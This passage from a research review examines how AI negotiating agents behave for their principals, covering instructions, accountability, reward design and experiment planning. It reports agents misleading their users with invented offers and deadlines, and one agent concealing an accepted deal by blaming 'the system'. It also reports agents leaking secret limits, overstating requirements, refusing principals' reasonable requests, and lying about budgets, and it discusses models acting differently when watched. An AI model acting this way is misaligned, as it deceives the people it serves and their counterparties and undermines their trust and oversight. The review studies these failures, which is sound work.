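The agents responded to what the other side wanted but often failed to ask for anything in return, and sellers were more accommodating than buyers. Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and the buyer is in a hurry. If the seller shortens the delivery time by 0.3 and changes nothing else, the concession c is 0.3 and the gain g is 0, so the seller has conceded without getting anything back. If the seller also raises the price by 0.2, g becomes 0.1, and the change is a trade.

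Cosentino and colleagues then made agents write down a concession and a demand before every offer. Individual offers looked more like trades, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Those agreements depended more on the first price named than on what the terms were worth to each side. In the experiments on process accountability, people made better trades once they understood the other side's priorities, but these agents did not, even when they understood them.

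AI sellers are not always soft. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations, sellers using OpenAI's models did better than the buyers, unlike the sellers in the house sale. Buyers won 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

Matches between different providers' strongest models give a good indication of whether Qwen's buyers were tough or its sellers soft, which self-play cannot show. Qwen got only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the others. Google's model got 48 per cent as a seller and 67 per cent as a buyer. Liang and Xu conclude that capable models create more value but do not necessarily win more of it. Anthropic's trial with its employees had suggested otherwise, because the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. But all those agents were versions of Claude, and Liang and Xu also found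 that the stronger of two OpenAI models won more as a buyer against the same seller.

Agents may also reach humanlike results in a different way. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that agents moved towards their partners' positions much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between two people. This difference matters for predictions based on human experiments, because a tough human representative often provokes the other side, and the resulting contest causes much of the harm.

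### What a principal's instructions change

Telling an agent to look after its principal's money does not always make it tougher. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a review of several ultimatum game experiments, reports that models tend to reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt explicitly tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. That instruction makes the agent easier to exploit in this game, because a pure maximiser accepts any offer above zero.

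An instruction about patience had a much larger effect on each side's share. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was by giving them its discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. The discount factors accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain, far more than the choice of model, who went first or the state of demand.

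A principal can also tell an agent to act as if the principal were more patient than it really is. This resembles Schelling's delegate who cannot yield, and it has the same weakness, because a real opponent would have to be persuaded that the principal is that patient. In the experiment, both agents took the stated patience as a fact.

Instructions about manner also affect results. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bianchi and colleagues (2024) used behavioural cues to raise agents' payoffs by up to 20 per cent. Cosentino and colleagues name aggression as one of the tactics that changed payoffs in that experiment. Shah and colleagues also report that Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) found that agents who came across as warm agreed more often and created more value in integrative tasks. As with people, the best manner probably depends on whether there is anything to trade. A persona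 can also have unintended effects. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, a simple persona changed how much risk agents took, which matters in negotiation because holding out for a better deal is risky.

In practice, principals write their own prompts. Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which different people wrote instructions for the same model. Differences between these principals carried over into the negotiated results and grew larger. This does not show that demanding principals do better, because one prompt can be clearer or cleverer than another without being tougher. A competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), with 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, also suggested that the strategy in the prompt is a central influence on results.

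Agents do not always follow their instructions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on consumer disputes and private sales, with a simulated principal who could approve or refuse a deal and could tighten the agent's limits partway through. The models succeeded without breaching their duties in 6 to 75 per cent of episodes, compared with 92 per cent for a simple rule-based agent. They revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of episodes. When the rule-based agent was made to reveal the limit in a single sentence, its gain fell from 0.70 to zero. Telling an agent to be tough would therefore help little if it then revealed its principal's limit.

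Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, looked more directly at agents that give way under pressure. For example, a car seller might tell her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. The agent reveals it when asked, then accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave. Li and Shi think this happens because training has taught models to defer to whoever they are talking to, which in a negotiation is the other side.

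Researchers tested 13 models on 36 situations, with and without seven loyalty rules in the prompt. Nine models failed the principal in fewer than a fifth of cases, while three failed in more than half. Those three rarely gave anything away and failed mainly by refusing reasonable requests, including some from the principal. The loyalty rules did not remove this problem, since agents that revealed less also tended to refuse more. An experimenter who counted only concessions might mistake such an agent for a tough negotiator.

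### When the principal is present

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that research on people who write prompts for their negotiators leaves out how much control those people keep afterwards. Pan, Lyu and colleagues varied this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). Each of eight models played each of seven bargaining games 100 times with a user on one side and 100 times without one, for a total of 11,200 runs. The same model negotiated for both sides, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

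Agents without a user got their side's payoffs and limits in the prompt, while agents with a user had to ask the user for them in a private channel. The user could give advice before and during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal, but could not see the agents' messages to each other.

The side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain was 36 per cent in a simple sale and 26 per cent in a game about dividing $100, but close to zero in the two games where both sides could benefit from trading items. Agents with a user made opening offers that were 0.30 standard deviations more extreme and concessions that were 0.37 standard deviations smaller.

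The difference in concessions is a little smaller than the 0.49 that corresponds to Druckman's average for human representatives. But Pan and colleagues measured the average size of each step, and agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. A seller who lowers the price by 20 in four steps concedes 5 at a time, and one who takes two steps concedes 10 at a time, but both end at the same price.

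This looks much like the effect of accountability on people. But the users also gave the agents advice, some of it to bargain hard. In one published transcript, the user told the agent to open with a "strong but negotiable" proposal. Pan and colleagues therefore added versions in which the user said less.

| User | Change in earnings | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
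|---|---|---|---|
| Advises throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Advises only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| None | – | – | 2.6% |

The passive user first repeated the payoffs and limits that the other agents had in their prompts, then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved every deal. An agent that reported to this user earned no more than an agent with the same goal and no user. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.5 per cent to a gain of 0.9 per cent, so any benefit must be small.

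Pan and colleagues also changed other parts of the user's role in some of the games, using four of the models. When users could no longer reject a deal, which should make agents less accountable, agents kept almost all of their gain (22.5 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent in the same games with the usual user). This result and the earlier one suggest that agents did better because of what users told them, not because they had to satisfy anyone.

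In another version, the user could read the agents' conversation, but this did not increase the gain either. This is a poor test of surveillance, though, because the agent's published prompt mentions a live user but not that the user can read the conversation, so the agent had little reason to negotiate as if it were being watched.

The passive user is also a weak form of accountability, because this user approves everything, whereas the manager in the human experiments judged the result and divided the reward. The comparison between versions covers earnings and misconduct but not concessions, so agents with a passive user may have bargained differently without earning more. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19 per cent more with an active user, but Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7 per cent more, which could be chance.

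In one respect, agents with an active user did resemble representatives who assume that their constituents want a win. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17.4 per cent of runs, compared with 2.9 per cent of runs without an active user. In one case, the user described a figure as a target and told the agent not to treat it as a minimum, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Presenting preferences as requirements was almost unrelated to earnings (r = 0.08). The agents may have assumed that users wanted them to do this, or they may just have lost the qualification when they passed the message on.

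The misconduct in the table includes telling the user about offers that nobody made and inventing deadlines. Most of the misconduct towards the other side consisted of inaccurate statements about the negotiation, such as overstating how far the opponent had moved. Some of these statements may be mistakes rather than deception, because an agent with a user has two conversations to keep track of and more chances to confuse them. The misconduct may therefore not parallel the human finding that representatives were more willing to deceive the other side than people who negotiated for themselves.

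Longer negotiations explain about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side, and confusion could explain some of the rest, but some agents did conceal what they had done. One told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Misconduct did not raise earnings. Its frequency varied greatly between models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 misleading its user in half of all runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in fewer than 2 per cent.

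### Why a "be tough" prompt does not test accountability

If an agent concedes less after a company tells it to bargain hard, this shows that the agent follows instructions. The company has acted like hawkish constituents, who can strongly influence a representative whether or not they check the result afterwards.

Accountability to constituents can make people negotiate tougher without any instruction, apparently because they guess that their constituents want a win. Benton and Druckman's uninstructed representatives seem to have made this guess. An AI agent prompted to "be tough" doesn't have to guess what its principal wants, so the experiment cannot show what the agent would have guessed.

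To test accountability, an experimenter would have to give every agent the same goal and instructions, and tell only some of them that the principal will read the transcript, score the result or choose a different agent next time. But an agent told "your principal will score you on the price" also learns that price matters more than a good relationship with the other side. If it then concedes less, it may be responding to that information rather than to being scored. A better message would say that the principal will score the result without giving the criteria.

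*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses conditions that a negotiation experiment could borrow. Some agents were told that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, and others that nobody was. A third group was told that researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring the session, which separates the effect of having an audience from the effect of being evaluated by it. In a negotiation experiment, the observer should be the principal, because a university researcher has no stake in the price of a car. In the experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, only listeners with a stake made people more competitive.

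The experimenter would also have to judge the agents by their offers rather than their explanations. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, how responsible agents said they were for a result had little to do with how much they had compromised.

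## What do the human findings predict for AI agents with demanding principals?

The human findings give good reason to expect an AI agent to bargain harder when its principal asks it to, but much less reason to expect this when the agent merely has to answer to a principal. Accountability seems to make people tougher mainly because they guess what constituents want and care what constituents think of them, and an agent may do neither. A principal's demands can reach an agent through instructions, which direct an existing model in one negotiation, or through training, which changes the model itself and so can make the agent tougher or softer even when nobody has asked for that.

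### The four human causes in an AI agent

Human representatives without instructions behaved much like those told to compete. An uninstructed agent would do the same only if it assumed that its principal wanted to win. Some agents seem to assume that the principal wants a deal. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained buyer, running on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. The buyer opened at $50 and offered its full budget of $56 on its second turn, so a deal at that price would leave it no surplus.

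This suggests that an agent with no stated wish will bargain more like one told to cooperate than like one told to compete, the reverse of the human result. The prediction deserves only moderate confidence, because the default varies between models and roles, and some of Pan and colleagues' agents made their users sound firmer than they were. The prediction that a stated wish will have a large effect is much safer, since the patience Liang and Xu wrote into their prompts largely determined how agents divided the gains.

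An audience would affect an agent only if the agent could detect that its principal will read or score the negotiation and had learned to act differently when someone does. Models learn from a great deal of text by and about people who performed for an audience, so an agent might copy their manner and sound firmer when its principal will read the transcript, without conceding any less. This prediction deserves little confidence because it rests on an analogy and on one experiment in which a passive user made no difference to earnings.

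The principal's control over rewards works differently for an AI agent, because a deployed model's parameters normally don't change during a negotiation. A prompt that threatens to replace the agent only describes a punishment, so it will probably have about the same effect as a plain statement that the principal cares a lot about the result. Training is closer to pay, because scores in training do change the model. We can be confident that training on a score will change how hard an agent bargains, but whether it becomes tougher or softer depends on what earns a high score.

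A learned norm of loyalty is the one cause that might be stronger in agents than in people, because a developer can train for it directly. A loyal agent should be equally firm whether or not its principal will examine the result. But loyalty doesn't always require toughness, since an agent that cares about its principal's interests should accept a good trade. It is also unclear whether current methods can produce this kind of loyalty; the loyalty rules that Li and Shi describe did not reliably do so.

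### Yielding to whoever is speaking

Li and Shi's explanation of why agents give way leads to a rival prediction. If training has made an agent agreeable to whoever is speaking, it should become softer as its opponent presses harder, no matter how demanding its principal is. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute agents' losing deals to earlier training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

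In 15,000 negotiations among five models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accommodating buyer, winning the smallest share of the gains (24.3 per cent) and closing the fewest deals (86.4 per cent). As a seller, however, it won 57.6 per cent of the gains and closed 94.9 per cent of deals. This suggests that the model does not simply yield to everyone, since it should then have yielded in both roles.

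Liu and colleagues tested buyers against sellers who begged, insulted them or refused nearly every offer. A buyer scored its share of the gains from a deal, 0 for no deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget or breaking the format rules.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
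| Qwen3-30B, trained to bargain | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

They attribute the untrained models' low scores against begging sellers to artificial empathy, but GPT-5.4 did almost as well against these sellers as against neutral ones. Its lower scores against the other two sellers may only mean that those sellers conceded less. The untrained Qwen buyer is a better example of giving in. It scored −0.37 against the unyielding seller, when failing to reach a deal would have scored 0, which suggests that it often offered more than it was allowed to spend.

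If agents yield because of what the other side says, they should bargain differently when they can't talk. Liang and Xu restricted some agents to numerical offers. This raised the buyer's share from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent when OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played both sides, but with Google's stronger models the sellers gained. Conversation therefore affects who gives way, though not in a consistent direction. Having one model play both sides is also a poor test of this prediction, because two equally agreeable agents might yield equally and reach the same deal as if neither had yielded.

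The rival prediction seems reasonable for weaker models but has little support for the strongest ones. It agrees with the human findings about principals who keep giving advice, because their advice can counter the opponent's influence on the agent. The predictions differ when the principal says nothing. An agent that guesses its principal wants a win would hold firm, while an agreeable agent would hear only from its opponent and tend to give way.

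### Training on what evaluators like

Developers often train assistants on people's judgements of their answers, so a principal who rates an agent may influence later versions of it. Whether this makes agents tougher depends on whether the people who rate them like toughness. The closest evidence comes from Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. They showed 180 crowd workers pairs of negotiations and asked which was better, then fitted a score for buyers to the answers:

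score = 1.01 S + 0.88 N + 1.10 A.

S is the buyer's share of the gains. N is how far the price fell from the seller's first request, as a fraction of the gap between that request and the seller's cost. A is how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices better than profit alone did.

The score gives a buyer a strong reason to settle. Suppose a seller asks $550 for a camera that cost $400, and the buyer will pay up to $500. A buyer who pays the full $500 gains no money but still scores 1.40, because it got the right camera for less than the seller first asked. At $450 it would score 2.20. A failed negotiation appears to score 0, since one agent that closed only 4.9 per cent of its deals averaged 0.098. Holding out for $450 therefore raises the buyer's expected score only if it succeeds at least 64 per cent of the time. If only money counted, any chance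 of success would justify holding out, because the buyer gains nothing by paying $500.

Oh and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to imitate the buyers in negotiations that people had preferred. When several products were on offer, its deal rate rose from 65.3 to 93.1 per cent and its average score from 0.99 to 1.46. Its score per completed deal rose only from 1.51 to 1.57, so nearly all the improvement came from closing more deals. When there was only one product, the training barely changed the score or the deal rate.

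This is some evidence that training on approval moves an agent towards what evaluators like, and that evaluators may care more about getting the right item than about a hard bargain. But the workers were judging other people's purchases, and the comparisons Oh and colleagues describe were between prices for the same item or between similar items. If nobody compared a deal with no deal, the 0 for a failed deal came from the formula and not from people's preferences. A company that blamed its agent for every concession might produce a much tougher agent.

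Firmness can earn a high score even under this formula. One method made buyers follow a rigid schedule that started at half their budget. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, this method closed only 76.7 per cent of single-product deals but averaged a score of 2.12, compared with 1.87 for ordinary prompting.

### What training counts a failed deal as

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train an agent on the value of its deals. The model negotiates many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The score for a failed negotiation largely determines how much risk the agent should take.

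Suppose an agent can certainly get a deal worth x, or can demand y and risk getting nothing. If training scores a failure as s, the demand has the higher average score when its chance of success exceeds

(x − s) / (y − s).

The table uses x = 0.5 and y = 0.7.

| Score for a failed deal | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Left out of the average | Any chance above zero |
| 0 | 71% |
| −0.3 | 80% |
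| −1 | 88% |

Zhang and colleagues write an agent's expected payoff as the chance of a deal multiplied by the average value of a completed deal, with failure worth 0. Leaving failed negotiations out of training removes the chance of a deal from this calculation, so the agent would have no incentive to avoid impasses. Training on users' ratings might do this by accident if users rate the deals they receive but not the negotiations that fail.

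Liu and colleagues scored failures as 0. Their Qwen buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to frequent deadlocks by about the twelfth round of training. Its average score hardly rose for a while, because a few excellent deals offset the failures. It then moderated its opening offers, and later lowered them again while keeping the sellers talking. By the end, it closed 92 per cent of possible deals, up from 73 per cent, and won 84 per cent of the gains in each, up from 24 per cent.

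In these results, the seller ran on the same model the buyer had trained against. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed 75 per cent of deals, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 per cent. The trained buyer still earned more on average (0.41 against 0.18), which is the trade-off expected of a tough representative. However, its methods may trouble some principals. For the product with the $56 budget, it told the seller at $30 that it could "go no higher".

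Bergemann and colleagues also scored failed negotiations as 0, but their agents bargained less hard. They first trained two Qwen models to imitate another model's negotiations. The larger one became a very selective seller, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 99.0 per cent, but the seller's share of each deal returned to about 40 per cent. They attribute this to the reward, which was 0 both for walking away and for accepting a deal that lost money, so closing a deal could raise the agent's reward but never lower it.

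For the larger seller, the change may have been an improvement. In its selective stage it won at most about 68 per cent of the gains in each deal, or roughly 34 per cent on average when failed negotiations count as 0. Afterwards it averaged about 40 per cent. The smaller model's buyer got worse. Before reinforcement learning it won 40.8 per cent of the gains in the 69.8 per cent of negotiations that ended in a deal, or about 28 per cent overall. Afterwards it won 20.4 per cent of the gains in each deal, so its average share fell even if every negotiation ended in a deal. The score for failure can't by itself explain this drop. Most of the available reward in this experiment was for valid commands and consistent offers, which may have weakened the incentive to get a good price.

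In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers and scored a failed deal as −0.3, below the 0 for the worst possible contract. The largest model raised its average payoff from 0.54 to 0.62 and still closed every deal, so a penalty for failure doesn't prevent a capable agent from bargaining harder. The buyer lost most of what the seller gained, and the joint outcome hardly changed. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, and the joint outcome rose. Human representatives often lowered joint outcomes when constituents watched them, but training on payoffs doesn't seem to lower them.

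The smallest model behaved differently. At the highest learning rate, its payoff per completed deal rose by 0.11, but its deal rate fell from 93.9 to 87.6 per cent, so its overall score, which includes failed negotiations, rose by only 0.05. As with people, a hard line helped only if the other side gave way. In the negotiations that failed, the model repeated much the same refusal to concede on every turn. It gained only against GPT-5.6 Terra, which came from the same family as its training opponents, and not against Claude Sonnet 5.

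None of these teams varied the score for failure while keeping everything else the same. Their models, opponents and tasks all differed, so the results show that training can change firmness but not how much of the change is due to that score. A penalty for failure may also sometimes have no effect, because all three teams used a training method that compares several attempts. If every attempt fails, the attempts all receive about the same score and the model has almost nothing to learn from.

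### An agent with several principals

A hawkish minority was enough to make human sellers competitive, and the same might be true of an agent that serves several people. Suppose four tenants send instructions to one agent. Three would accept a rent increase of up to 5 per cent, and the fourth forbids anything above 2 per cent. An agent that tries to obey everyone will hold out for 2 per cent, because this satisfies all four limits. The strictest tenant therefore determines the agent's position, even though the agent gives that tenant's instructions no special weight.

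The doves would have more influence if they sent an instruction that conflicted with the hawk's, such as "do not let these talks fail". The agent would then have to choose between them, and its default might determine which it followed. If people follow hawks because they already assume that constituents want a win, an agent that assumes its principals want a deal might follow the doves, even if they were the minority. The order of the messages or the authority of each principal could also matter, much as status did among human constituents. This is conjecture, since the human experiments did not test how a model combines conflicting instructions.

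### A test of accountability and stated wishes

An experiment could separate these predictions by independently varying three things: whether the principal scores the result or never sees it; whether the principal states no preference, asks for cooperation or asks for a hard bargain; and whether the task is distributive or integrative. This gives 12 conditions, all with the same payoffs and limits in the prompt. Agents that expect a score should not know the scoring criteria, for the reason given in the previous section.

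The opponent should follow fixed rules, as the simulated one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment does, so that any difference comes from the agent. The experimenter could then repeat some conditions with an opponent that pleads and threatens but makes the same offers. This would show whether agents yield to words alone. The test with hostile sellers could not show this, because the sellers' offers may have changed too. Running a scripted negotiator that concedes at a constant rate would also show how well a fixed strategy does. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that their experiment lacks this comparison.

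| If agents | Being scored, with no stated wish | Stating a wish | Pleas and threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess as people do | Makes them concede less | Softens them if the wish is cooperative, but changes little if it is competitive | Have little effect |
| Only follow instructions | Has no effect | Moves them in the direction requested | Have little effect |
| Yield to the speaker | Has no effect | Matters less as the opponent keeps talking | Make them concede more |

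The human findings also predict that scoring will make agents softer, or at least no tougher, when the principal has asked for cooperation. The integrative task would show whether any toughness costs the principal money. The experimenter should record concessions, impasses and payoffs separately, and count each impasse at its real value to the principal.

Impasses have to be reasonably common for this to work. Liang and Xu's agents reached an impasse too rarely for a useful comparison. The experimenter could narrow the range of acceptable prices or shorten the deadline until about a tenth of negotiations end in impasse under the softest conditions.

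### How many negotiations would it take?

Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level. For a difference of d standard deviations between two conditions, the number of independent negotiations needed in each is about

2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The average effect in the human experiments, r = 0.24, corresponds to d = 0.49. Detecting an effect of that size requires about 65 to 70 negotiations per condition. Testing whether accountability has this effect under one stated wish but no effect under another requires about twice as many per condition, because the difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect alone.

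For impasse rates of p₁ and p₂, the number per condition is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

An experiment needs about 200 negotiations per condition to distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but would need about 2,300 to distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent, so it is worth making the task harder first to raise the rates.

An experimenter could run 200 negotiations with one model in an afternoon, but that would not be equivalent to testing 200 people. People differ in temperament and experience, while repeated runs of the same model differ only because it picks its words partly at random. More runs give a better estimate of how that model responds to that prompt, but they don't show whether another model, or the same model with a reworded prompt, would respond the same way.

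If the effect of accountability differs between models, running each model more times cannot make up for testing too few models. Suppose accountability makes agents tougher by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but this effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.4. Even with unlimited runs of four models, the standard error of the average would be 0.4/√4 = 0.2, and an effect of 0.3 would not be significant. With 16 models, the standard error would be 0.1, and the effect would be significant. Variation this large is plausible, since an active user helped one Claude model far more than another in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

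The experimenter should therefore use many models from several developers, with many scenarios and wordings, and treat runs that share any of these as related. Tabacof and Joglekar do this for scenarios. They ran each seller through 1,152 negotiations but counted them as 64 groups of 18, because the negotiations in each group came from the same random seed. But they trained each version of a model only once, so they can't say how much the results would change if they trained it again. An experiment on the score for failed deals would need several training runs for each score, because running more negotiations with the same trained model doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.
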